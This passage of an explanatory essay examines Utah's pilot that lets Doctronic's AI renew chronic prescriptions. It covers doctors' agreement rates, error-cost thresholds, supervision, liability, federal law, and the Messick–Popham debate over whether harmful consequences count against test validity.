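| Renew | 72% | 91% | 6.5% |
| Pass to a doctor | 28% | 69% | 8.7% |

When doctors didn't agree with a renewal, they usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought the renewal appropriate. This way of counting favors the AI, because second doctors reviewed only cases where the first had objected. If they had also reviewed the approved cases and objected to 5% of them, only about 86% of the renewals would have had the support of every doctor who reviewed them.

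The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case from the information the AI had collected, so they might not notice if it had failed to ask an important question. Missing facts were a large part of the problem when members of the public consulted chatbots in Bean and colleagues' trial. There are also some facts the AI can't collect. As a commentator pointed out in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, whereas Doctronic's AI can't.

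The two kinds of error in the table also have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a renewal would be wrong, *H* the harm if it is, and *D* the harm of delaying a renewal that would have been fine. Renewing is the better choice when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*D*, which means when

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If a wrong renewal is 20 times as harmful as a needless delay, the AI should renew only when *p* is below about 4.8%. If it is 200 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.5%. An allergy tablet and a blood thinner therefore need different thresholds, and an agreement rate averaged over 190 drugs can't show whether the AI is cautious enough with the dangerous ones.

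Experts who read the list of drugs found problems that the average had not shown. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. It also proposed that the AI ask about bleeding before every refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and send the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying.

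### Supervision and liability

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. This is a good defence of the first phase, but it hardly applies to the third, when doctors will no longer see most of the renewals. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued supervision by doctors.

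Liability matters more as supervision decreases. The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the state called for removing the malpractice clause and said the damages limit should not apply to renewals, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The company had obtained malpractice insurance for the AI, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). However, Michelle Mello of Stanford considered the contract unclear about who would be accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

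Professional discipline is weaker than usual here. A doctor who renews prescriptions carelessly can lose a licence and a career, but the AI has no licence, and the state agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled. The remaining deterrent is that the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

Utah therefore relies on supervision for now, backed by liability. Whether the trial moves to the next phase is supposed to depend on observed performance. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026. It allows one extension of up to a year, but it is unconfirmed whether the state granted one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic's trial among the state's four on 9 October.

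One of the others goes beyond renewals. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors. Acne is a sensible place to start because it is visible and rarely urgent. But when Doctronic's AI renews a prescription, a doctor has already chosen the drug, whereas Nolla's AI has to choose it itself. Good results with renewals are therefore only weak evidence that AI can write first prescriptions safely.

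### Federal law and proposals to license AI

Utah can waive only its own rules. State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That is a weaker basis than permission, since a later administration could reverse the decision.

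The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. The Associated Press report implies that the bill had not become law by July 2026. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

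Under the bill, states would decide whom to authorise and the FDA would review the product. The bill does not set an exam, so the result would depend on what evidence each of them required. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing framework for AI with common standards of readiness for practice, TechTarget reports. An exam could be part of it, as it is for people, mainly to exclude systems that lack basic knowledge. The framework would still need a replacement for medical school and residency, and Utah's phases are a small version of one. It would also need rules for when a developer must repeat the process, because developers can replace a model overnight, while a newly licensed doctor changes slowly. Mello raised a similar concern about vendors that make large changes to a tool after a health system has accepted it.

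### When harm counts against validity

Messick held that harm counts against the validity of an interpretation when it comes from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. Suppose a man with a headache consults an app whose maker calls it "expert-level" because the model scored 95% on a medical licensing exam. He doesn't mention that the pain came on suddenly, and the app tells him to rest when he actually has a bleed on the brain. An exam question would have included when the pain began, so the exam never tested whether the model would ask. The harm therefore comes from construct underrepresentation and counts against calling the model expert-level.

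If the app gave bad advice because the model had earned much of its score by picking the longest option, the harm would come from irrelevant variance and would count against the claim too. But if the app advised him to go to hospital and he stayed at home because he feared the bill, the harm would not count against the maker's claim about what the score meant.

The label can also cause harm by itself. If the maker had said only that the model answers 95% of exam questions correctly, the man might have called a doctor as well. The FTC's order addresses this kind of harm, since it lets DoNotPay keep selling its service but restricts what the company can say about it.

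Refusing to allow a useful system can also hurt people. If a regulator rejected a good model because an automatic grader had failed to recognise its correct answers, construct-irrelevant difficulty would have harmed patients, and that harm would count against interpreting the low score as a lack of knowledge. More often, the regulator withholds a system for reasons unrelated to any score. The resulting harm belongs in the last cell of Messick's table, on the consequences of use, where the advice was to compare a proposed use with the alternatives.

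Utah's memorandum makes this comparison. In it, the office concedes that a dispensing record omits recent laboratory results, which matter most for long-term illness, the kind the trial covers. But pharmacists in most states are already allowed to give some refills without seeing a patient's full health record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring full records could exclude many of the people the trial is supposed to help. The office decided to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video or phone appointment, and to ask those who declined why.

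The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. That number is a poor measure of the benefit of faster renewals. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. He included in that share people who can't afford the drug, and the AI can't help with affordability.

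### Should consequences be part of validity?

Measurement theorists argued over this question in a 1997 issue of the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice*. James Popham thought that testers should study the consequences of tests but not call them validity. He thought validity was about whether the inferences people draw from scores are accurate, and that adding social effects confused the concept. William Mehrens also wanted to separate the accuracy of an inference from the wisdom of acting on it, just as a diagnosis can be correct even if the treatment fails.

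Lorrie Shepard replied that people use tests to achieve something, so a claim that a test suits a purpose includes a claim about what will happen when people use it. Evaluating the test's suitability therefore means checking that claim too. Robert Linn had a more practical concern, and expected testers to give consequences less attention if the profession moved them out of validity. Messick agreed with Shepard and Linn, subject to the rule about the source of the harm.

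The table applies the two positions to possible events in Utah and in the DoNotPay case.

| Event | Messick | Popham and Mehrens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI renews a blood thinner without asking about bleeding, and the patient bleeds | Counts against validity if the earlier tests never checked what the AI asks | The missed question shows that the inference was inaccurate; the injury matters for policy |
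| The AI renews a drug correctly, and the patient has an unforeseeable reaction | Does not count against what the test results mean, but matters in deciding whether to use the AI | Outside validity |
| The state ends the trial, and patients run out of medicine | Matters in deciding whether to use the AI | Outside validity |
| Lawyers find that DoNotPay's letters are poor, but no customer has yet lost money | Counts against validity | Counts against validity |

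In most of these events, the two sides would want the same facts but would classify them differently. The FTC's order fits the narrower view well, because it requires DoNotPay to have evidence that its claim is true but not to show that customers are better off. The dispute hardly affects AB 489, since anyone can check whether an AI has a licence.

The dispute matters more in Utah, where it affects what evidence Doctronic must still provide. Popham's view makes agreement with doctors the main evidence of validity and leaves whether patients benefit as a separate question for the state. For Shepard, because the company has claimed that faster renewals will help people keep taking their medicine, the case for the trial is incomplete until someone shows that they do. The state's spring 2026 update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*,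 reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefit were scheduled for later phases. Starting with safety is sensible, but it means the state could let the AI work with much less supervision before anyone knows whether it keeps more patients on their medicine.
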